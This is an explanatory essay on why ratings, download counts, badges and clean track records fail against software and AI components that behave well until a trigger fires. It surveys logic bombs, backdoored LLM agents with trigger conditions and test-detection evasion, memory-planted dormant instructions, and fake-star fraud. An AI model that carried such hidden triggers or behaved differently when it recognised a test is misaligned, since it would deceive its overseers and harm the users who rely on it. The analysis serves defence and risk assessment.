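# Why good reputation signals fail against components that behave well until triggered

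## Reputation signals and components that wait for a trigger

People who install software rarely inspect it. They look at how many others have installed it, how those people rated it, whether the store has given it a badge, and how long it has been around without trouble. They do this with phone apps, browser extensions, the code packages that programmers build into their own programs, the AI models that companies download, and the add-ons that AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text) load for particular jobs. These signals all summarise past behaviour. They can separate a careless product from a careful one, but they are much less informative about a product that someone has built, bought or altered to behave well until a later condition is met.

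A hypothetical calendar assistant reads its user's calendar, suggests meeting times and sends invitations. Users can also let it read their mail. It updates itself automatically and fetches a list of public holidays from a website once a day. A million people have downloaded it, its average rating is 4.8 out of 5, and the app store shows a badge beside its name. Nobody has reported any misuse of data in two years. If the assistant contains a rule that will one day make it copy its users' calendars to a stranger, then until that day its downloads, rating, badge and lack of reported misuse could look exactly as they would without the rule.

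The assistant is a *component*, a part that one party makes and another uses inside a larger system. Its *publisher* is whoever controls what is released under its name at a given time, who may not be the person who wrote it or earned its ratings. A *reputation signal* is a public summary of other people's experience or approval, such as the 4.8 or the badge. The *track record* is the history of the component's observed behaviour in use, here the two clean years. A *trigger* is the condition that makes a component switch from serving the user to harming them, and *defection* is the switch itself. A component is *dormant* if it will do harm once its trigger occurs but has not done so yet.

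### The two jobs of a reputation

Buyers learn about a seller's past from its reputation, which also gives the seller a reason to behave well in future. Economists separate these two functions because they address different problems. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of the field, distinguishes hidden information, where the seller has a fixed quality that buyers gradually learn about, from hidden action, where the seller decides each time whether to make an effort and buyers cannot watch. A finished film is a case of hidden information, since its quality no longer changes and reviews help people guess it. Hidden action arises when, for example, a restaurant owner can quietly switch to cheaper ingredients.

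Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, call the two jobs signaling and sanctioning, and they use a web service to show what signaling depends on. The same program handles every request, so some clients may fare worse than others, but only by chance and never by the provider's choice. One client's experience is therefore good evidence about the next client's. This inference fails for a component with a trigger. The same program serves all million users of the calendar assistant, but it can treat the staff of one company differently from everyone else, or treat everyone differently after a certain day.

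Sanctioning works through the seller's future income. Tadelis gives an example in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. A buyer pays $15 in advance for an item that costs the seller $5 to send. A self-interested seller who keeps the money and sends nothing earns $15 this month but makes no sale next month. A seller who delivers earns $10, the buyer concludes that the seller is honest, and next month the seller can take another $15 without sending the item. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, delivering now is at least as profitable as cheating when 10 + 15δ ≥ 15, or when δ is at least one third, provided buyers think honest sellers are common enough to trust a stranger. The prospect of a second sale then leads self-interested sellers to deliver in the first month, so buyers can't distinguish them from honest sellers by that month's behavior. The self-interested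 sellers cheat in the last transaction, when no later sale depends on their record.

Both jobs are also narrower than a single score suggests. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise anyone applying the theory to ask what the reputation is for. The assistant's 4.8 mostly reflects how well it finds meeting times. Few of the people who rated it could judge what else the program might do with a calendar.

### The conditional policy

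Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper of August 2026 that also analyses defences, writes the behaviour of a compromised system as a conditional policy. A policy in this sense is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. With *a* for an action and *s* for the situation, the idea is

$$
p(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
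p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0,\\
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1.
\end{cases}
$$

The system follows its benign policy while the trigger condition *T* is false and its malicious policy when *T* is true. Matsuoka splits the situation into four parts: the user's current input, the state of the environment (retrieved documents, descriptions of available tools), stored memory, and the state of the surrounding software, including its rules on what the system may do. A trigger can depend on any combination of these.

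According to Matsuoka, an attacker wants the harmful action to succeed when *T* = 1, ordinary usefulness to stay intact when *T* = 0, and accidental activations to be rare. Achieving the last two aims also earns good reviews. A component with a well-made *backdoor*, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has placed in software or a model for a trigger to activate, therefore tends to have a good track record. Every observation in that record comes from the benign case, *T* = 0. The record's value depends on how likely the trigger was to occur during those two years, which can be calculated.

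Ordinary software can also contain components that wait for a trigger, which security researchers call logic bombs. *TriggerZoo* (2022) is a dataset of Android apps with planted logic bombs. In one example, a few lines of code check whether the phone is on a Russian network and has two cameras. If both are true, the app takes a photograph and sends it to a server. Otherwise it runs normally. *TriggerZoo* classifies the condition separately from the behaviour it triggers, which is sensible because any condition can be paired with any behaviour.

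Code that waits for a condition can be harmless, as when a calendar program does nothing until nine o'clock and then rings. *Difuzer* (2021), which describes a tool for finding logic bombs in Android apps, therefore starts with sensitive operations that run only under a condition, keeps those that look out of place for the kind of app, and calls only the malicious ones logic bombs. Reading the user's location, for example, is normal for a navigation app but out of place in a calculator. This test is hard to apply to the calendar assistant because its job is to read appointments and send messages.

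The hidden rule, which Matsuoka calls the implant, is separate from the trigger. A trigger phrase sent to a system without the implant may do nothing, and an implant whose trigger never arrives may stay inert for good. One person may plant a rule in a widely used component, and someone else who discovers or obtains the phrase may use it much later, so the implanter's silence offers little protection. Matsuoka also describes a two-stage version, in which one message writes a dormant rule into an agent's memory and a later message activates it. Each message looks less suspicious than the two would together.

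This matters particularly when reputation is used as a sanction, because the threat of a bad reputation may be aimed at the wrong person. If a contractor planted the rule in the calendar assistant and a stranger triggers it, the publisher's reputation suffers, even though the publisher may have known nothing about the rule.

### What triggers respond to

Lists of triggers vary with the software being studied. *Demystifying Hidden Sensitive Operations in Android apps* (2022) gives the main categories for Android apps as time, incoming text messages, location, system properties such as the phone's manufacturer, and the presence of other apps. Matsuoka's list for AI agents adds the tools and permissions an agent holds, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Five kinds are enough for judging reputation signals.

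| The trigger responds to | In the calendar assistant | What the user could notice beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase | An invitation arrives whose title contains a certain project name | The phrase is in plain view but looks ordinary |
| A date | The clock passes 1 March | Everyone knows the date; nothing connects it to the assistant |
| A place or user | The account belongs to one particular company | Nothing |
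| A permission | The user lets the assistant read mail | The request, since the user has to agree to it |
| A sign of being tested | The assistant finds no trace of a test device | Nothing; ordinary users never see the test |

With a phrase trigger, anyone who can get text to the component can choose when it misbehaves. The phrase can be a rare string, but Matsuoka notes that it can equally be two or three ordinary terms from some trade appearing together, which nobody would find odd. Date triggers need no outside contact. One app in *Demystifying Hidden Sensitive Operations in Android apps* compares the current time with the time of its first launch and, once more than a day has passed, collects information about the programs running on the phone. A reviewer who tries the app for an hour would miss this.

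When a trigger depends on a place or a group of users, ratings can stay high even after a component defects, because most reviewers are never harmed. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built working examples by further training Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Their triggers included the name of a town, such as Reykjavik, a network address within a certain block, a request in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and a formal, bureaucratic style of writing. The harmful actions included deleting a folder, changing a password and transferring money. The model carried out the harmful action close to 100% of the time when the trigger was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. The tests used simulated office, banking and everyday tasks, so they don't measure how common such models are, but they do show that a model can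 confine its harmful behavior almost perfectly to the trigger. A customer who writes only in English could use the model with the French trigger for years and have nothing to report.

Permissions can act as triggers in two ways. A component may check what access it has and change its behaviour accordingly, or its harmful rule may already be active but failing for lack of access. Matsuoka discusses an experiment with self-spreading instructions in an agent framework, where a filter blocked the harmful command but left the agent infected, so it could become harmful if its permissions later changed. In the calendar assistant, tapping "allow" is the only trigger in the table that the user activates, though a scheduling tool's request for mail access is unlikely to alarm anyone.

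A component that uses test detection does harm by default and behaves well only when it recognises signs of a test environment. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, distinguishes this from code that runs only if it finds an expected feature of its target, such as a particular network domain. *Difuzer* presents a logic bomb that detects testing by checking whether it is running in an emulator, the simulated phone on which analysts often run apps. This kind of trigger mainly undermines the badge, because ordinary users would meet any visible harm from the first day and their ratings would show it. To fool both reviewers and customers, an attacker has to add another condition or keep the harm out of sight.

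Language models may pose a similar problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, warns that a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one than in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. It cites Hua and colleagues, who in 2025 deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. A model must be able to recognise a test to have this kind of trigger, but many models may have that ability without any harmful rule that depends on it.

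### Where the change happens

Triggers also differ in what has to change before the harm begins. The user's chances of noticing depend more on how that change reaches the component than on what the condition is.

An unchanged component contains everything it needs to cause harm on the day it is installed. *T* goes from 0 to 1 because something outside the component changes, while its files and version number stay the same, so a user has no event to notice. There is still something in the component for an examiner to find, though it may be well hidden.

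An update replaces the policy itself, so it needs no hidden condition. The publisher changes the component's behavior by choosing when to issue the release. Before that release, the component may have contained nothing harmful, and the publisher may have bought the name only the week before. The two clean years are then a record of different code, and possibly of a different publisher.

Some updates do require the user's approval. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* for Chrome extensions explain that when an update adds a permission that carries a warning, the browser disables the extension until the user accepts. In *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update* (Flo, 2023), a developer asked on a forum for extension authors how many users they might lose through such a change. Chrome's Oliver Dunk replied that the browser disables an extension only if the new permissions make a non-trivial difference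 to what it can do. But an update that only uses existing permissions in a new way doesn't need approval. If the calendar assistant can already read appointments and send messages, it can start sending the appointments elsewhere without asking the user for anything.

Registries, the public lists from which people pick components, can also miss changes in behaviour. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of changes in servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. It could measure changes only in the fields for which the registry keeps versions, so a server that changed its behaviour but not those fields would count as stable.

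The remaining route is outside content that the component reads while it works. Agent skills are especially exposed to this. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as folders holding a file of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) points out that content a skill fetches can contain instructions, and can change after someone has decided to trust the skill.

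*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 17.7% of the skills on the marketplace clawhub.ai fetch untrusted third-party material such as web pages or social media posts. An outsider can plant instructions in that material without changing an honest publisher's skill. The paper also reports that 2.9% of skills rely on remote code or instructions that nobody can verify in advance, so whoever runs the remote address can change the skill's behaviour at any time after review. Planted instructions may also outlast the page they came from. Matsuoka counts an instruction that the agent reads once and acts on immediately as a passing hijack, but if the agent saves the instruction to memory and reloads it in later sessions, the system has acquired a dormant rule that was not in any release.

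A user has almost no chance of noticing a change made this way. The calendar assistant would still fetch its holiday list from the same address, and the screen would show the same version number. The assistant would not ask for consent again either. Li and colleagues describe the trust model of agent skills as a single approval that persists, so permission given on the first day still applies after the fetched page changes.

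## What ratings, download counts and badges record

Each of the calendar assistant's signals comes from someone who saw part of what the program does, usually what appeared on screen. The table lists the usual signals, including the star that programmers can give a project on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code.

| Signal | Who produces it | What they could observe | What it leaves out |
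|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | Users who choose to rate | Whether the app works and is pleasant to use | Anything that happens off the screen |
| Written review | Users who choose to write | The same, and sometimes a harm they traced to the app | Harm that nobody traced |
| Download or install count | The store's own systems | That a device fetched the app or still has it | Whether anyone was satisfied |
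| GitHub star | Anyone with an account | The project's page | Whether they ever ran the code |
| Store badge | The store or a certifying company | Whatever the review covered on the day | Later releases, and conditions the review never met |
| Personal endorsement | A friend, colleague or customer | Their own use | What the program does for or to anyone else |

Google Play, the main store for Android apps, accepts ratings only from people who have installed the app on a device registered to their Google account, according to *FairPlay* (2017), a paper on fraud in the store. *Moderately Mighty* (2025), a study of whether an app's code predicts its popularity, notes that the score Google displays is not the plain average of all ratings and varies with region, device type and app version. Two people who look up the assistant on the same day may therefore see different scores.

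Download totals partly measure age, since they keep growing for as long as an app stays in the store. The Chrome Web Store counts browser extensions differently. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports that, according to the store's support staff, the "users" figure counts the copies of Chrome that have the extension installed and have contacted Google's update servers in the past seven days. Someone who installed an extension three years ago and forgot about it is still counted in every week they open the browser.

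A GitHub star takes one click and no installation. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) describes starring as a way to show appreciation or bookmark a project, and cites earlier research in which stars did not correlate highly with downloads or installations. A colleague's recommendation is more informative than these counts in one respect, because the listener can ask how long the colleague has used the program and what for. But the colleague has seen only what other users see. Only a badge could in principle cover what users can't see, because a reviewer can inspect the program's internals, and the badge's value depends on whether the reviewer did so.

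### Why quiet theft leaves the rating alone

Suppose the calendar assistant starts copying its users' calendars to a stranger tonight. It will still suggest meeting times as well as before, and nothing will be missing from their calendars. A few weeks later, some of them may receive a convincing fake invoice that mentions a real meeting. Their mail provider, their employer and everyone invited also knew about that meeting, and nothing in the invoice will connect it to the assistant.

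The theft affects the rating only if a user notices a harm, connects it with the right program and goes back to the store to complain. Even then the average moves slowly. If 100,000 people have rated the assistant at an average of 4.8, and the store shows a plain average to one decimal place, 500 one-star ratings lower the average to 4.78, which still displays as 4.8. It would take more than 1,300 to lower the displayed rating to 4.7. A single written review explaining the theft would be more useful than all of these ratings, if people choosing an app found it among the praise.

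### Signals set against measured safety

Some security training still treats a rating as a safety test. *ConGISATA* (2026), a framework for assessing people's security habits, marks a person down for each app on their phone rated below three and a half stars. Several studies have checked whether such signals correspond to safety, though each measures safety differently.

Hsu and colleagues come closest to measuring harm. They studied extensions that were in the Chrome store between July 2020 and May 2023, including 10,426 that Google removed for containing malware and 226,762 with no known problem. Among extensions with any ratings, the median was 4.997 out of 5 for malware and 5 for the others, so a high rating is almost no help in spotting malware. Fake reviews could explain the malware's high ratings, but Hsu and colleagues doubt that they were widespread, because 52% of the malware extensions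 had no ratings. The share was 32% among extensions with no known problem, so a missing rating is a slightly bad sign. Popularity did not protect users either, since a quarter of the malware extensions had more than 5,000 users, compared with a far smaller share of the others.

An older study looked at how much access apps ask for. Chia, Yamamoto and Asokan (2012), in *Is this App Safe?*, gathered 1,860 Android apps, 5,943 Chrome extensions and 27,029 Facebook apps in 2011 and counted the permissions each requested. To keep a handful of enthusiastic votes from dominating, they adjusted each rating for the number of people behind it:

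$$
\text{adjusted rating} = (\text{rating} - 3) \times \log(\text{number of ratings})
$$

On all three platforms, this figure rose slightly as permissions rose, and popular apps asked for more permissions than others. If users marked intrusive apps down, the figure would have fallen. Popular apps may need more access because they do more. Chia and colleagues did not analyse any code, and they warn that a long list of permissions does not imply malice. They also worry that if the most popular apps ask for many permissions, people may stop treating such requests as a warning.

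*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps with the data-safety labels their developers filled in for Google Play. Over 90% of the apps had at least one inconsistency between the two, and mismatches were common even among highly rated and widely downloaded apps. The study compared only developers' disclosures, and neither document necessarily matches what the app does.

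GitHub stars carry some information about careless code. *Same Name, Different Server*, the census of servers that connect AI applications to outside tools, also scanned the code of 14,353 of them for weaknesses such as network access without a password. A server's stars had essentially no correlation with its number of findings (0.008), though popular servers also tend to be larger, which raises their count. Serious weaknesses were less common among popular servers, with the scanner reporting one in 7.5% of the most-starred tenth and 11.1% of all servers. After adjusting for the size and age of the code, the odds of a serious finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. These results cover only mistakes, and a rule planted on purpose may not look like a mistake to the scanner.

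Combining many signals into one score does not make them reliable. Libraries.io's SourceRank adds up 18 measures of a software package's popularity and upkeep, including its stars, its contributors, its age and the number of other packages that depend on it. In *SourceBroken*, Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues (2025) tested SourceRank on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. In an older dataset, the score clearly separated malicious packages from harmless ones. They then collected 122,398 newly uploaded packages over 80 days, 210 of them malicious, and the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. Their best F1 score was 14.87%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious packages caught, and a perfect score is 100%.

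Malicious packages were so rare in this sample that it would be hard for most tests to score well. But Montaruli and colleagues also found that SourceRank had done much better on the older data mainly because it deducts five points once a registry has removed a package, so it was marking down packages that somebody else had already caught. In this sample, Libraries.io had recorded the removal of only 6 of the 210 five months later.

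### Trust seals and adverse selection

Certifying companies offer to look behind the screen on the user's behalf. In the 2000s the best known was TRUSTe, whose privacy seal appeared on sites such as eBay and Microsoft's. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, sets out when a seal should raise anyone's confidence:

$$
P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})
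$$

TRUSTe's seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, checked this using the company's data. SiteAdvisor's machines entered a fresh email address into each web form and counted the junk mail that followed, and they installed each download on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 5.4% failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of some 528,000 sites without it. This means 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a user who saw it had reason to be slightly more careful. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

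If a seal is easy to get, the sites that visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from it and have the most reason to apply. Economists call this *adverse selection*. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, took its fees from the companies it certified, and had revoked two certifications in ten years. By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Later applicants could benefit from the good reputation that early members had given the seal. TRUSTe's publicity quoted a customer, Realty Tracker, which credited the seal with an increase in registrations. That endorsement may well have been sincere, but Realty Tracker could count only its own registrations and was in no position to know whether other holders deserved the seal.

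TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Its best defence, which Edelman partly concedes, is that the seal concerned privacy policies, and a site could send its members hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, later settled a complaint alleging that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

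BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample failed SiteAdvisor's tests. The group is too small to prove that the seal worked, and few sites wanted a seal with those requirements. The programme later closed to new applicants.

App stores also review what they distribute, so a listing serves as a minimal badge. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, followed the Chrome store for four years and found 17,021 extensions still available that closely resembled ones Google had already taken down. Most were identical or nearly identical copies. Removing a bad extension took months or even years. If a store can miss a copy of something it has already banned, its approval is weak evidence about a new program that hides its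 behaviour. Some extensions have also kept a store badge after turning harmful.

### Buying stars, reviews and accounts

All the signals discussed so far could be honest, but many are for sale. Merchants sell GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. StarScout, a tool built by He and colleagues, looks for bought stars in GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024, a period with 326 million stars.

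StarScout looks for two patterns. The *low-activity signature* picks out accounts that starred a single project and did at most one other thing, in the same project on the same day. Some real people also try GitHub once and leave, so StarScout ignores any project with fewer than 50 such stars. The *lockstep signature* picks out groups of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 projects in which each project received stars from at least half that number of accounts within 30 days. Merchants who sell stars and promise to deliver them quickly find this pattern hard to avoid.

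Together the two patterns flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million of them through lockstep. Fake accounts star famous projects as camouflage, so He and colleagues kept only projects that had probably bought stars. Each project needed at least one month in which it gained more than 50 fake stars and these made up over half of the stars it gained. Fake stars also had to make up more than a tenth of its stars overall. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

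Nobody can directly prove that a star is fake, but two checks support StarScout's method. It found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed, and 90% of the 18,617 projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Most of these projects were probably malware. Their contents disappeared with them, so He and colleagues inferred this from the names, which advertised pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, and from similar projects still online. One project still online contained code that stole cryptocurrency and had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect. A comment on its page, apparently from a victim, warned of the malware, but the star count did not reflect it. About 84% of the 18,617 projects were active for less than ten days.

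Among projects that stayed online longer, buying fake stars was followed by little growth in genuine ones. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, while a 1% rise in genuine stars was associated with a 0.36% gain. After those two months, past fake stars were associated with slightly fewer genuine ones. These are correlations, and the fake stars may not have caused the decline, since careless maintainers may both buy stars and lose readers.

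This trade is older in app stores. *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019) describes agencies that inject fake downloads and charge different prices for different stores, presumably because some stores are harder to fool. Some apps also pay ordinary people to install and review other apps. *Erasing Labor with Labor* (2022) examined 319,000 reviews of 60 apps that offer such payments and found near-identical pairs of reviews in 47 of the 50 most suspicious clusters. Rankings of agent skills have been inflated in similar ways.

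Paid reviewers who use real phones are harder to spot from the store page. *RacketStore* (Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues, 2021) therefore collected data from the devices of paid promoters and ordinary users. The project's slides, *SaTC CORE Small Deconstructing and Neutralizing Search Rank Fraud*, report that paid promoters each had about 29 accounts and had written about 209 reviews, compared with 3 accounts and 2 reviews for ordinary users. Paid promoters posted a review around 10 days after installing an app, compared with 85 days for ordinary users.

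A platform can respond by giving less weight to new accounts, but this creates demand for old ones. An *aged account* is one that somebody registered long ago, and perhaps used normally, before selling it. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale at 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024, at a median price of $157. Some sellers on underground forums state whether an account is aged. These accounts were on networks such as Instagram and YouTube, and prices for app-store accounts may differ. In both cases, the buyer gets a history that someone else built.

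Platforms therefore need to look at behaviour as well as age. In He and colleagues' data, only about a third of the accounts in fake-star campaigns were throwaways used for a single day, and the lockstep accounts had been active for about as long as ordinary ones. GitHub counts every star equally. He and colleagues suggest that it give more weight to stars from active users and from developers who use the project in their own software, and that it silently discount suspicious ones. As examples of systems designed to resist bad input, they cite the review filter at Yelp, the site for rating local businesses, and the reputation system at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Fraudsters adapt to these measures too. Some sellers of Facebook likes, for instance, have imitated realistic activity to escape detectors that look for sudden bursts.

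### What the signals are good for

Ratings and counts still help with problems that users can see. A calendar program that crashes, loses appointments or fills the screen with adverts will collect bad reviews. Waiting also helps, since someone who refused any GitHub project less than a month old would have avoided most of the projects that He and colleagues caught. Chia and colleagues found that apps with names resembling popular ones had ordinary average ratings but did worse than the originals once the number of ratings was taken into account, so checking that number can help expose a copy. A publisher's bad record is also informative. In Hsu and colleagues' data, developers who had published any malware extension had published almost five on average.

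These checks work against attackers who are in a hurry or whose product visibly fails, but much less well against patient ones. SourceRank awards a point to any package that is at least six months old, and Montaruli and colleagues note that an attacker can earn that point by publishing harmless code, waiting six months and then adding the malicious part. The package's age would be genuine, and its downloads and stars could be too.

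Some ratings and download counts are faked, recording installs that never happened or praise from people who never liked the program. Better detection can remove these and make the remaining figure more accurate. It can't help when a rating accurately records someone's experience, but not of the thing a user needs to know about. If the calendar assistant's downloads and ratings are all genuine, a fraud filter has nothing to remove, and the people who gave those ratings still don't know where their calendar data goes.

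## What a clean track record proves

If all of the calendar assistant's ratings are honest, its downloads are real, and nobody has traced any harm to it in two years, that history should be some evidence that it is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dormant component would have been to cause a reported harm in those two years, and for some triggers the likelihood is zero.

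### How clean uses change the odds

In a large group of similar components, let *p* be the share that are dormant and *q* the chance, on any single use, that the trigger occurs and somebody notices the harm and reports it. If the trigger occurs once in a thousand uses, but only one victim in a thousand connects the damage with the component and reports it, *q* is one in a million.

A dormant component gets through one use without a report with probability 1 − *q*, and through *N* independent uses with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. An honest component always gets through, leaving aside false accusations. Dividing the dormant components that still look clean by all the components that still look clean gives

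$$
P(\text{dormant} \mid N \text{ clean uses}) = \frac{p(1-q)^N}{p(1-q)^N + (1-p)}
$$

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Nobody knows the true *p* for calendar apps, so the table uses an assumed value of 1% and shows the result after 10,000 clean uses.

| Chance per use of a reported harm (*q*) | Chance that a dormant component stays clean for 10,000 uses | Chance that a clean component is dormant |
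|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | About 5 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.37% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 0.99% |
| 0 (the trigger is a future date) | 100% | 1% |

In a group of a million components, 1% would be 10,000 dormant ones, which behave well until triggered. Let *q* be the chance that a single use triggers a dormant component. If *q* is one in a thousand, on average fewer than one of the 10,000 would still have a clean record after 10,000 uses each. If *q* is one in a million, about 9,900 would, and each component would need about 2.3 million clean uses before the dormant share of those with clean records fell from 1% to 0.1%.

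The middle column is also the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if a component is dormant than if it is honest. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the assistant contains a rule that will activate on 1 March, it was certain to look clean before then, just as an honest assistant was. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99 even after ten million more clean uses in February.

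Software engineers use aquantity similar to *q*, called *testability*. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define it informally as how likely a faulty program is to fail when somebody tests it. If engineers knew that any fault would show itself at least once in a thousand tests, a modest run of clean tests would nearly rule faults out. But Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that engineers usually can't establish such a minimum, because it is hard to show by experiment that a very unlikely event is impossible. Chance determines *q* for an accidental fault, whereas whoever writes a hidden rule chooses the condition that triggers it and has every reason to choose one that makes *q* small.

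Requiring a long clean record therefore removes badly made dormant components, which trigger too often, and leaves the well-made ones. Suppose half of the dormant 1% have a *q* of one in a thousand and half have a *q* of one in a million. After 10,000 clean uses, the chance that a component is dormant falls from 1% to about 0.5%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from components with the rarer trigger.

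### Predicting the next two years

A user may care less about whether the assistant is dormant than about whether it will do harm while they have it. Strigini and Povyakalo study this question for safety-critical systems, such as software in a car. They assume that faulty software fails at whatever rate makes the prediction worst. That rate is intermediate, because a high rate would already have caused failures and a low one will probably cause none in the next period. If there is a 50% chance that the software has no relevant faults, and a fleet of cars has run for a year without failure, the chance of another clean year is above 80% even in this worst case. If the chance of no relevant faults is 90%, the chance of another clean year is above 95%.

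Under their method, a component with a 1% chance of being dormant has at most about a 0.25% chance of causing its first reported harm in the two years after two clean years. But the figure climbs back towards 1% as the forecast reaches further ahead, because a clean record of fixed length gives less information about a longer future. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same limit under looser assumptions about what the assessor believed beforehand. It also finds that after any failure, worst-case confidence in an unlimited clean future drops to zero, since the software certainly has a fault.

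The 0.25% figure holds only if *q* is the same in the next two years as in the last two. For a rule that triggers on 1 March, *q* is zero until the end of February and may then be very high, so the calculation does not apply. The figure also covers only reported harms.

### When a good rating raises suspicion

Components that behave well until triggered may earn good ratings more often than honest ones. Many honest apps come from hobbyists who never ask for a review. Someone who plans to steal from many people first needs many users, and may spend money on a polished design, quick replies to complaints and a free version without adverts.

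Suppose that 100 of 10,000 components are dormant, and that 60% of dormant components earn a rating of 4.8 or more, compared with 20% of honest ones. Then 60 dormant components and 1,980 honest ones have the high rating. The chance that a highly rated component is dormant is 60 out of 2,040, or 2.9%, almost three times the 1% rate among all components. These percentages are invented, but Edelman's figures for TRUSTe's privacy seal show the same pattern. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal.

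A component that misbehaves only when triggered can earn a good reputation even if every rating is sincere, and combining several signals doesn't solve the problem. An assistant's rating, download count and lack of complaints all come from much the same people using much the same features, so they partly repeat the same evidence.

### The rule of three and the problem of counting

Doctors have the same difficulty when a new operation has gone well every time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of a simple formula, which they credit to Hanley. If an event has not happened in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. This is the *rule of three*. It comes from asking which probability *u* would give a clean run only 5% of the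 time:

$$
(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

If an assistant has been used 10,000 times with no reported harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of reported harm is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses tomorrow would lead to about 300 reports of harm. If only one victim in a thousand reports the harm, the same record is compatible with harm in up to 30% of all uses.

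The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that cautious upper limits may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using any other available information. A calendar app with 100 clean uses has a limit of 3%, and one with 10,000 has a limit of 0.03%. This doesn't show that the less-used app is a hundred times as dangerous, since neither has harmed anybody.

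The *n* in the rule of three has to count independent trials. If a million people open the assistant on 28 February, they test it with a million different calendars and perhaps several hundred kinds of phone, but on only one date. For a date trigger, two years of use by any number of people amounts to about 730 trials. Even those 730 don't support a forecast, because the rule applies only if tomorrow is a random draw from the same distribution as the days before it, and an attacker chooses the trigger date deliberately.

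Ordinary software has milder versions of this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row when road conditions suddenly change. Inputs that cause failure tend to come in clusters, so a program can run for a long time without encountering a cluster. A companion paper on a nuclear plant's protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), concludes that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

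They also find that in some scenarios a perfect run justifies less confidence than a run with a few failures. Isolated failures suggest that the tests are reaching different parts of the program, whereas a perfect run may mean either that the program is reliable or that the tests were all alike.

### Operational profiles

A failure rate is always specific to an *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions under which people use a component. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

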